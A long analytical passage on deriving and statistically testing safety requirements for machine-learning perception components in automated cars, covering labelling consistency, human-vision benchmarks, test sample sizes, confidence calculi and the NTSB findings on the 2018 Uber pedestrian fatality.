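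Changing the limit to 0.44 m² would reject this detector, but a limit on the average still cannot rule out a short run of large errors. If the component is off by 2 m for 144 frames in an hour and perfect for the rest, its mean squared error is about 0.0016 m², far below either limit.

These failures all occurred because the team did not write the model requirements in the template used at component level. That template requires engineers to state the number of frames and the probability of failure, and the model requirements contain neither. Once an accuracy score replaces the limit on runs, testing that score cannot detect a long run.

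Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some errors persist, and that in the worst case a blind spot or a gap in the data is certain to cause a failure until someone corrects it. They say developers must eliminate such failures even if the average failure rate is low. Any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and the team must repeat the safety process. This rule could catch the askew camera and many clusters of errors.

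Taken literally, though, the rule against reproducible failures conflicts with the recall requirement. Once training has ended, the model makes the same mistake each time it processes the same image, so every missed marking in the test data is reproducible. The rule would prohibit all of them, whereas the recall requirement allows almost 9% of markings to be missed. The team presumably means failures that recur across different images with something in common, but developers would need a definition of "something in common" before they could apply the rule.

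### Dividing the operational design domain

All these scores apply to a single set of conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into partial operational domains (PODs), each describing a specific situation. They derive the scores for the first, POD0, and then create more PODs by varying one attribute after another. In their illustration, POD0 has sunshine and POD1 has rain. Each requirement lists the PODs in which the model must meet it, and the team adds PODs until they cover every part of the ODD that affects the model.

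AMLAS suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately, but combining them prevents a good score in dry weather from making up for a bad score in rain. That could happen in the stop-sign use case if the 0.90 was an average over all conditions.

The quality of the division depends on the choice of attributes. Engineers have to leave some out to keep the number of PODs manageable, and the case study's method includes recording what they omit. The case study gives ambient temperature as an example of an attribute that may not matter for lane detection. But *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) includes extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade a car's camera. Both could be right, since ordinary temperatures may be harmless, but an engineer who relied only on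 the case study might leave out extreme temperatures too.

The second paper shows how a team might build the list. It starts from a classification of thirty things that can degrade a camera, such as misalignment, ageing electronics, scratches and electromagnetic interference. Experts select the relevant ones and assign each a few discrete states. A program then lists the possible combinations within each of five groups, leaving out those that cannot occur. The groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, and each combination becomes a condition under which the component must meet its performance requirements. The paper describes the approach using assumed expert opinions, so it does not show how well the approach works in practice.

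The five groups contain 252 combinations in total, which a team could plausibly test. These leave out combinations across groups, such as a scratched lens in poor light. Multiplying the group sizes gives about 81 million combinations, although some could not occur. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues plan to develop ways of finding the most critical PODs. Until they do, a complete table for each group could give the false impression that the whole ODD is covered.

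Merging PODs can hide a similar gap. Suppose a team has tested a detector on dry roads by day and on wet roads at night. If the team merges the two descriptions attribute by attribute, the merged POD includes dry and wet roads, by day and at night, so it appears to cover wet roads by day and dry roads at night, which nobody has tested. Listing the separate PODs beside each requirement, as the case study does, would let a reviewer notice the gap.

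The definitions of the states also need care. The second paper suggests calling a lens scratch "low" if AI perception can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection. A requirement to detect objects normally with a "high" scratch would then be impossible to meet by definition. Defining the states by a physical measure, such as the share of the lens the scratch covers, would avoid this.

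Finally, the method excludes faults that affect only the frame rate or cause the camera to drop frames, because they do not change the content of an image. That is reasonable for a component that examines one image at a time, but the lane-centring requirement counts 143 frames, which would take 4.8 s if a fault slowed the camera to 30 frames a second. The car would need a separate monitor for the frame rate.

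### What the links are worth

A table in the case study links each requirement to the one above it and cites the paragraph that justifies the link. For the accuracy score, that paragraph gives the 97.3%, the 88.9% and the reasons they differ. A reviewer can find the weak step in a few minutes and ask for the evidence behind the mitigations. A reviewer can also question SMIRK's 93% and the stop-sign component's 95%, but cannot recalculate them because neither has a comparable chain of figures.

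The links also help when something changes. An engineer who replaces the camera can trace the frame rate to the 143 and 94 frames, and from there to the recall and precision thresholds. Without the links, the old thresholds might remain in use because nobody remembered how they were derived.

However, linking two requirements does not make the derivation between them valid. Shahbeigi and Hawkins had already written in their survey that traceability between levels is not enough, and that engineers must also explain why the lower-level requirements are adequate and sufficient. The case study's table contains all the links, but its argument does not fully provide this explanation. The case study asserts that every model requirement has its basis in system safety, yet a detector can meet all four model requirements and still violate the perception requirement in every frame.

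Shahbeigi and colleagues attribute many of the omissions to lack of space. They promise a longer paper with the full derivations, a comparison with FRET and more on confidence. In July 2026, the University of York's *Research papers* page listed the case study but not the longer paper. Shahbeigi and co-author Burton have since worked with Zou and colleagues on structural causal world models, which address the conditions for safe operation more generally. The longer paper could resolve some of the problems, especially if it explained the growth factor and the mitigations. But fixing the unit of the squared error and the reset after one good frame would require changes to the requirements themselves.

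## Experiments on human labelling and perception

Both published derivations end in scores that testers calculate by comparing a detector's output with human-drawn labels. The thresholds are therefore meaningful only if the labellers know what they are labelling and label it consistently, and experiments show that even specialists often don't.

### The same pages, four weeks apart

In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) describe what they call concept evolution, in which a person's idea of a category changes while they label examples of it. Someone picking out travel-related web pages might accept a restaurant review at first and later decide that restaurants don't count.

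*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports an experiment in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times (standard deviation 6.8 percentage points) and changed the labels of about 37 pages. With only nine experts, the average is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76% to 87%.

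For most of the experts, the category itself had probably grown or shrunk between sessions. The average alone doesn't show this, because random mistakes could produce the same figure. An expert with a fixed idea of the category, who chose between two labels and got a random 10% of pages wrong in each session, would give 82% of pages the same label both times. But random mistakes would change "yes" to "no" about as often as the reverse. The team tested for this symmetry, and the labels of six of the nine experts failed the test. With 37 changes, a split of 25 to 12 is enough to fail.

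Inconsistent labels can result from a fault in the requirement as well as noise in the data. Suppose a detector must find 95% of pedestrians, and the test images show 940 people on foot and 60 cyclists who have stopped with one foot on the ground. The detector finds 930 of the people on foot and none of the cyclists. If the labeller counts the cyclists as pedestrians, the detector scores 93% and fails. If the same labeller leaves them out a month later, it scores 98.9% and passes. Both sets of labels are valid because the requirement doesn't specify whether a stopped cyclist is a pedestrian. The labeller is therefore left to make a safety decision about whether the car must detect stopped cyclists.

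The usual remedy for bad labels is to have several people label each image and take the majority label. This works well against random slips. If each of five labellers is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. When the instructions are unclear, however, a majority vote can hide the ambiguity. If 40% of labellers would call a stopped cyclist a pedestrian, a panel of five will do so about 32% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. The larger panel produces very consistent labels that exclude stopped cyclists from the pedestrian class, although nobody has considered whether that is safe.

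*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) points out that incomplete or ambiguous labelling guidelines lead people to interpret a concept differently, and that screening out poor workers doesn't prevent this but can penalise honest ones. It adds that comprehensive guidelines are often impractical to write, even for concepts that seem simple.

### Recording the doubtful cases

Kulesza and colleagues' solution, structured labelling, lets people record their doubts while labelling. In Amershi's illustration, people decide whether web pages are about cats. In the ordinary method, they put each page into one of two piles. With structured labelling, they can also make named groups within the piles, such as "lions" or "cat poster", and later move, merge or split them. Someone who decides after 150 pages that posters don't count can move the whole group at once, without remembering which pages were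 posters. In a second version, the software also suggests a group for each new page.

People in the experiments revised their labels significantly more often and labelled more consistently with structured labelling, and they preferred it to the ordinary method. For a safety team, the named groups may be more useful than the extra consistency. A group called "cyclist, one foot down" identifies a case that the requirement leaves unresolved, and the team can send it to the engineers responsible for the whole car. The tool can't resolve the case, however, and a labeller who always puts the group in the wrong pile will still look very reliable because their labels are consistent.

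Park (2024) tested a later tool, DynamicLabels, in which machine learning practitioners refine their set of labels using suggestions from a crowd. In a study with 16 participants, the suggestions helped them notice conflicts and borderline cases that they could have overlooked. The same difficulty has reappeared in the evaluation of generative AI. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators of "reasoning" or "fairness" tend to skip defining the broad concept explicitly in measurable terms. Without that definition, they say, it is unclear what to measure or how to interpret the results.

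Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the web-page experiment as evidence that unclear concepts damage the data used to train safety-related components. The principle also applies to labelling pedestrians, but the 81% figure shouldn't be applied there. Most pedestrians in a camera image are unmistakable, so labellers would probably agree with their own earlier labels far more often than they did for web pages. Most disagreements would involve people who are partly hidden, on wheels or getting out of cars, and some of those are the people a car is most likely to hit.

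### Using human eyesight as the standard

When nobody can define a concept, another option is to write requirements that don't depend on a definition. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the component's decision either. Engineers can then measure how much frost or blur people tolerate and require the component to tolerate as much.

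To list the changes that matter for safety, the team started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, and kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. They then checked 50 ready-made image effects from two software collections, found that 45 matched an entry on the list, and chose eight for the experiment: changes to colour channels, contrast and brightness, defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise.

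These effects have different settings, and the same setting can affect images differently. For example, brightening may make a car easier to see in a dark photograph but hide it in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the visible damage instead of the setting. Their score, $\Delta_v$, is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus a published measure of how much visual information remains, so a score near 1 means very little is left.

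About 2,000 people recruited online then saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and had to choose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each effect, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and damaged images and collected five answers to every image, for a total of 80,000 answers across all effects. They sorted the pairs by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the value at which people did significantly worse on the damaged images than on the originals.

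For each effect, the team set one limit where people's accuracy drops and another where their answers begin to differ from those given for the undamaged image. The table shows the limits for the four effects that the team tested on both ordinary photographs and the very small images in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

| Effect | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: same answer | Small images: accuracy | Small images: same answer |
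| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each limit leads to a requirement. For frost on photographs, the component's accuracy on images with $\Delta_v$ up to 0.84 must be at least as high as on the originals. On images with $\Delta_v$ up to 0.91, it must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the frost is barely visible. The second requirement can be tested without correct labels, so nobody has to decide what counts as a car.

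This improves on "the component shall be robust to frost", because an engineer can test it and trace the number to an experiment. But the limits depend on the images, as the table shows, and Hu and colleagues say the limits can't be reused for a different kind of image. A manufacturer that changes to a lower-resolution camera may therefore need a new experiment. The team found that limits based on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, matched those from the full set, though some agreement was inevitable because the full set contains both subsets.

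The limits also depend on how many people take part. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on undamaged images. If the experiment has 250 answers at some level of frost, their accuracy would have to drop to about 92.7% before the difference became significant. With 2,500 answers, a drop to 94.3% would be enough, so the tolerated range would probably end at a lower level of frost. A larger experiment could therefore lead to a weaker requirement even if people saw equally well in both.

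### Why all thirteen models failed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The size of the failures varied widely. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% on small images with altered contrast, while the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, fell only from 99.53% to 99.08% on photographs with added noise.

ResNet50 had almost no chance of passing, because the test requires strong evidence that accuracy doesn't fall at all. Its measured drop was 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with that much scatter, its accuracy would have had to be about 1 point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which would put it above 100%. Any model whose accuracy was truly unaffected by noise would pass about one time in 20. The test was much easier for the people in the experiment, because their tolerated range extended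 until there was significant evidence of a drop.

A team could solve this by stating how large a drop it will accept. ResNet50 would have met a limit of 1.5 points with 95% confidence. But the human experiment can't determine that limit, because the limit depends on what the car does with a wrong answer.

Both requirements are relative, like the robustness property that neural-network verifiers prove, so a component can meet them with wrong answers. Hu and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a classifier that recognises one car in three both before and after a change in brightness. The requirements have to be combined with a minimum accuracy on undamaged images, and setting that minimum means returning to the question of what counts as a car.

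Another limitation is that the damage score suits changes such as blur and noise, but not movement or rotation of the object. Shahbeigi and Hawkins mention research that uses human perception as a benchmark for geometric changes in driving images.

### When human-level perception is enough

If a component meets these requirements with a suitable minimum accuracy, the car is safe as a result only if the set of domain assumptions, $D$, includes something like this: a person who saw only the camera's images and controlled this car, with its delays and brakes, would avoid the obstacles. This assumption can fail in several ways. Hu and colleagues expect engineers to be able to check these requirements against those of the whole system and use them in safety cases, but leave that work for the future.

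The participants looked at photographs, which show less detail than a driver sees on the road. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 100-degree view has about 19 pixels per degree, so a person half a metre wide and 80 m away is about 7 pixels across. A driver with normal eyesight can distinguish about 60 points per degree, or about three times as much detail. If people can't recognise a pedestrian in the photograph, the component can miss a pedestrian whom a driver would have seen and still comply with the requirement.

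In darkness or thick fog, radar or a thermal camera may detect what no driver can, but a requirement based on human eyesight sets no standard for these conditions. Drivers who can't see well can slow down. For the car to do the same, it must detect that the damage to the image has passed the tolerated limit. It can't use $\Delta_v$ for this on the road, because calculating $\Delta_v$ requires the undamaged image. The team would need another measure that works on a single image, and evidence that it agrees with $\Delta_v$.

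Reaction time also matters. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 s to begin braking and an automated car takes 0.5 s. At 20 m/s, the car can recognise an obstacle 20 m later than the driver and still stop in the same place, so it could be safe with slightly worse perception. A car that takes 2 s has to recognise the obstacle 10 m earlier than the driver, so human-level perception may not be enough. The requirements contain no time limit. Hu and colleagues removed the checklist entries that deal with time because an effect applied to one image can't represent a delay or a frozen picture.

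The 200-millisecond viewing time was meant to make the comparison between people and machines fair, but a driver can watch an unclear shape for a second or more and see whether it moves. With longer to look, people would probably recognise cars in more degraded images, and the component would have to tolerate more degradation. The published limits therefore describe only what people can see at a glance, a narrower scope than the paper's title suggests.

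Finally, people and models can be equally accurate but make different errors. Hu and colleagues' accuracy score counts missed cars and false detections equally. Suppose a model looks at 1,000 images with cars and 1,000 without. On clear images, it misses 10 cars and reports 10 that aren't there. On images with frost, it misses 20 and makes no false detections. Its accuracy is 99% in both cases, so it meets the requirement even though it misses twice as many cars in frost. Separate limits on misses and false detections would reveal the increase in misses.

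Average error rates would not show whether the errors are shared. If each of 1,000 drivers has a 1% chance of overlooking a car parked on a bend at dusk, about ten will overlook it, and a driver who misses it today will probably notice it tomorrow. A model with the same average error rate may recognise nearly every parked car, but every vehicle that uses it may miss this one whenever the light is low. The manufacturer can correct all those vehicles with one update, but only after somebody discovers the problem.

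## What statistical testing can show

Once a requirement has a numerical target and the test images are labelled, developers have to decide how many tests are enough. They can work this out with a short calculation if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Tests of learned components often meet neither condition, and researchers have proposed several ways to allow for this.

### How many successes are enough

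Suppose a detector must find at least 95% of pedestrians. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The team wants a detector that violates the requirement to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the team needs 59 successes and no failures to claim with 95% confidence that the detector meets the requirement. This confidence level means that the test passes an inadequate detector at most one time in 20, not that this detector has a 95% chance of being adequate. That chance also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

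This test also rejects many adequate detectors. One that finds 97% of pedestrians has about a 17% chance of passing. The team can allow one failure if it runs 93 tests, or two if it runs 124, but it must choose the number of tests before it sees the results.

When $p$ is small, $n$ is roughly $3/p$. In the lane-centring case study, Shahbeigi and colleagues allow perception $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ failures an hour. Confirming that rate would take about 640 million failure-free hours, or 73 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. Burton argues more generally that a lower target failure rate requires a more exact way of estimating the rate. Teams therefore run their tests on single-frame scores instead, and rely on the derivation to connect those scores to the hourly target.

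### Fifty-nine images of one pedestrian

A camera that takes 30 frames a second can collect 59 images of one pedestrian in two seconds. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the first image, it will probably do so in the other 58, so the team learns little more than it would from one image.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of images by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of images of each pedestrian and $\rho$ measures how similar the results for one pedestrian are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. If a test has 10,000 images of 100 pedestrians and $\rho$ is 0.5, it is equivalent to about 198 independent images. If there were no misses in 10,000 independent images, the team could claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.03%. With 198, it can claim only that the rate is below 1.5%. A team that has seen no misses can't estimate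 $\rho$ from its own results, so it is safest to count pedestrians instead of images.

The test data may also contain a different mix of conditions from the road, as with the detector that missed 1% of people in its test but half of them on a wet day. Burton says that nobody can perfectly describe how often each input occurs in a setting as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate approximates the real one.

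The 59 successes are evidence only about the version tested, because retraining can introduce errors on images that the old version handled correctly. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a team tries 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of exactly 5%, and tests each on 59 fresh images, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. If the team reuses the same images and keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the result may reflect how well the model fits those images more than how well it will perform on the road.

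### A label error rate of 1%

The lane-centring case study requires a precision above 99.5%. If testers check each reported lane marking against a label, and 1% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect detector would score 99.0%, so no detector could be expected to pass.

The team can correct for this if it knows the label error rate $e$. A detector with true precision $p$ has an expected measured precision of

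$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

If $e$ is 1%, a measured precision of 98.51% corresponds to a true precision of 99.5%. But the correction is very sensitive to $e$. If the team knows only that $e$ is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the same measurement could correspond to a true precision anywhere from 99.0% to 100%. To estimate $e$ to within 0.1 percentage points, the team would have to check about 38,000 labels against a source it trusts.

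Testers could save work by re-examining only the apparent errors. If a detector with a precision of 99.5% reports 10,000 markings, about 50 are false. Because of label errors, testers would count about 149 as false, and experts re-examining these would find that about 100 are real markings. This works if the label errors are random. But if the labellers and the detector both mistake seams of tar for paint, the labels agree with the false detections, so these are not among the 149 that the experts re-examine.

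### Combining tests with evidence from operation

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel et al., 2022) addresses several of these problems in one calculation. In its example, a component looks for stop signs on public streets in Germany. The chance that it misses a sign without warning the rest of the car must be below 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. If the team tests 100,000 images of stop signs, the component must miss fewer than 149. A component that missed 200, or exactly 0.2%, would fail because the true rate might be higher than the measured one.

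They then change the assumptions one at a time. The last column of the table is calculated from their limits and rounded.

| What the calculation includes | Limit on the miss rate that testing must show | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing alone | 0.20% | 148 |
| The component is used outside its intended conditions 0.05% of the time | 0.15% | about 105 |
| A monitor also catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | about 160 |
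| GPS also detects most use outside Germany | 0.25% | about 190 |
| 0.1% of labels are also wrong | 0.15% | about 105 |

Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails when used outside the intended conditions, because nobody can test a representative sample of all unintended conditions. If such use exceeded 0.2% and nothing detected it, no test result could meet the target. They also assume that every label error hides a real miss. With testing alone, this cautious assumption lowers the limit from fewer than 149 misses to fewer than 64, so label errors can matter as much as a runtime monitor.

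The 30% comes from assuming that the monitor catches 85 of 200 misses and then allowing for chance. But a component that missed 200 signs in the test would fail even the loosest limit in the table, so the team would have to estimate the monitor's performance from fewer misses. There is also no term for false alarms, so a component that attached a warning to every answer would meet the target even though the car could never use that component.

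Kläs and colleagues consider it questionable to quantify the performance of monitors that recognise unfamiliar inputs, because developers have no representative set of such inputs to test them on. These monitors may still be useful, and they recommend them as a last line of defence. They name correlated and biased data as threats and leave them for later work, although correlation could invalidate the example. If the 100,000 images showed only 1,000 different signs, and all images of the same sign gave the same result, even a test with no misses would be inadequate, because confirming a miss rate of at most 0.2% with 99.99% confidence takes about 4,600 independent successes.

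### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, deal with the mismatch between tests and use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often a classifier is wrong within each cell, and weight the cells by how often real inputs fall in them:

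$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate in cell $i$, $Op_i$ is the share of real inputs that fall in that cell, and $\lambda$ is the chance that the classifier gets a random input wrong.

They explain the method with a classifier for points in a square. In the data, the closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they divide the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, and assume that all points in a cell have the same true label. They estimate each cell's weight from the density of the data, and its failure rate by testing random points in it. The average failure rate is 0.30% unweighted and 0.49% weighted. The weighted rate is higher because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common.

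The published upper limit of 0.4899%, at 97.5% confidence, is suspiciously close to the estimate of 0.4891%. Dong and colleagues give a variance of 0.000004, which would make the limit about 0.88% under their formula. They seem to have left out a square root, unless the column labelled as variance contains the standard deviation.

More worryingly, the classifier was wrong on 1.80% of ordinary test points, more than three times the published limit. If those points were drawn the same way as real inputs, this error rate directly estimates the probability that the limit applies to. Part of the difference may come from cells without labelled data. In these cells, the method treats the classifier's most frequent answer as correct, so a classifier that is wrong throughout a cell appears perfect there. This step assumes that the classifier does better than chance in every cell, which Dong and colleagues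 state as one of their seven assumptions.

An image has too many possible values for this kind of grid, so the method uses a neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimates the weights from these, and measures failure rates around a random sample of images. It was applied to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage, and to a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. Both tests compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to provoke mistakes. Adversarial training made the underwater classifier more reliable. On the ground robot, it reduced mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the weighted estimate suggested that the gain in robustness was not worth the loss.

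### Turning doubts into numbers

A bare score such as "98% recall" doesn't show how much evidence there is behind it. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, observe that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement, how to choose a suitable target value and how much confidence the result deserves. They express both the component's properties and the evidence for them in Subjective Logic, a calculus that records uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and combine the results to see how much confidence a safety claim deserves. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the usual formulae are

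$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2},$$

where $b$ is belief, $d$ is disbelief and $u$ is uncertainty. Without any tests, $u$ is 1, and it shrinks as results accumulate.

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) give the example of a component that recognises construction signs so that a self-driving car on a highway can return control to the driver. The component found 470 of 480 signs, a recall of 97.9%. The uncertainty is 0.004, and the corresponding 95% interval for the true recall is 95.6% to 99.1%, so they suggest 95.6% as a cautious figure.

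They then discount this result for calibration (how well the component's stated confidence matches how often it is right), which lowers the cautious figure to 94%. This step is hard to justify, because the component found 470 signs whatever confidence it attached to them, and any misses due to poor calibration are already among the other ten. The discount has about the same effect as discarding more than half the test images.

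A further discount accounts for combinations of conditions that are absent from the data. With this discount, the cautious figure is 91% if the data cover 99% of the combinations and 70% if they cover 90%. The discount addresses a real gap, but it is the same whether the car never meets the missing combination or overlooks every sign in it. Herd and Burton say more empirical work is needed to find out how well such results capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

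More recent papers extend the approach. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) considers a component that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formula gives an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so the method adds more uncertainty to account for doubts about the dataset's quality. The result then shows this doubt, but someone still has to decide how large it is. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) carries such values up through a whole argument and recalculates them when the model changes. It acknowledges that pieces of evidence are often not independent, for example when several metrics rely on the same dataset.

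### A separate estimate for each situation

*CUBICS* uses the same formulae but keeps a separate count for each situation, such as rain at night. If the car calculates an 80% probability of one situation and 20% of another, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second. The method then combines the results for each situation according to how often it occurs.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates after 5,000 rounds. The researchers then tested a current type of object detector on a public set of driving images. The table shows its results for detecting people.

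| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure doesn't show how badly the detector performs in fog. Combining the situations also gives 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, partly because some situations have few examples.

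The 22 results indicate that the detector is almost certainly worse in fog at dawn or dusk. If its true recall in fog were 65% and the results were independent, it would find five people or fewer only about once in 16,000 such tests. *CUBICS* classes this situation as needing more testing because the uncertainty is high, but further tests would mainly show how much worse the detector is. If the 22 people came from only two or three images, however, there would be much less evidence than the count suggests.

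The separate counts depend on knowing which situation the car is in. The researchers counted some of the clear-day results as fog results to imitate mistakes about this. Miscounting just 1% of them would raise the estimated recall in fog from 25% to about 51%. It would also cut the uncertainty by more than 60%, so the wrong estimate would look better supported than the right one.

The method has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Failures can cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night. Old results count as much as new ones, so a detector's earlier successes still count after it has deteriorated. The method also can't account for situations nobody has defined. The number of situations grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and showing 95% recall in every one, at 59 successes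 each, would take about 3.5 million independent successes. The researchers suggest grouping situations, but this would bring back some of the averaging the method was meant to avoid.

### Three verdicts

Herd and Burton's construction signs can illustrate three easily confused verdicts. The first is that the component meets its requirement. If the requirement is 95% recall, 470 successes out of 480 are enough to support this verdict, provided that the images are independent, correctly labelled and typical of use.

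The second is that the evidence is too weak to tell. If the requirement is 97% and every value of the true recall was equally plausible before the test, a measured recall of 97.9% still leaves about a 15% chance that the true recall is below 97%. For anyone who accepts the discount for calibration, the evidence is also too weak for the 95% requirement, because the cautious figure is then 94%. *Uncertainty in Demonstrating Requirements* (Lee, 2015) points out that safety requirements are often stated as definite criteria while the evidence for them is uncertain, so it is difficult to establish definitively that a system meets them. More tests, better labels or a more representative sample can show whether the requirement is met.

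The third verdict is that the component meets its requirement, but the requirement does not ensure that the goal is met. Suppose the component recognises construction signs only from 50 m away. If the car is travelling at 31 m/s, the driver, who must take control before the car reaches the roadworks, has 1.6 seconds to do so. As with the 45 m braking requirement, a larger test would not reveal the problem, because the testers count only whether the component recognised each sign. Burton therefore treats the absence of significant specification insufficiencies (gaps or errors in what was specified) as an essential claim that needs its own argument.

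To reach the third verdict, someone has to compare the requirement with the goal, on paper or by observing the whole car. Driving can't realistically confirm a very strict goal, but a single collision in which every component met its requirements shows that a requirement is missing or mistaken, or that an assumption was false.

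## What accidents and deployed systems reveal about requirements

Accident investigators sometimes examine a system that worked as designed and still hurt someone. They look for causes and ways to prevent a repeat, but don't classify their findings as failures of correctness, sufficiency or consistency. That classification is a later interpretation and is sometimes open to dispute.

### A pedestrian away from a crossing

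On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crossing at that point. The system was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip.

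The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated "other" objects as stationary and generally expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it did not predict that she would be in the car's path.

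The designers had not programmed the software to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. The software could still use a person's movement to predict that they would cross there, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to act if the danger was real, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was still travelling at about 39 mph when it hit the woman.

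The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

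The path prediction relied on a false domain assumption, so its requirements were incorrect for that road. People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed there, but the software did not account for it. The company trained its operators to watch for these pedestrians, and operators said they met them routinely. A test that checked only whether the system detected an object would have counted those 5.6 seconds as a success.

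The braking rule has a fault that a reviewer could find by reading it. The design defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. After the one-second delay, the system would brake as hard as those limits allowed only if doing so could still avoid the collision. With a stationary obstacle, it never could, because the car would have travelled towards the obstacle for another second. The system could therefore brake that hard only if the obstacle moved or the system revised its estimate. In every other emergency, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

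Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the woman. If it had started braking at once within its original limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking built up so slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. But when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away and needed about 42 m to stop within its original limits. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes. They suggest that the prediction mattered more than the delay.

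Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere and kept an object's history when the classification changed. Uber also removed the delay and let the car brake hard even if that would only reduce the impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

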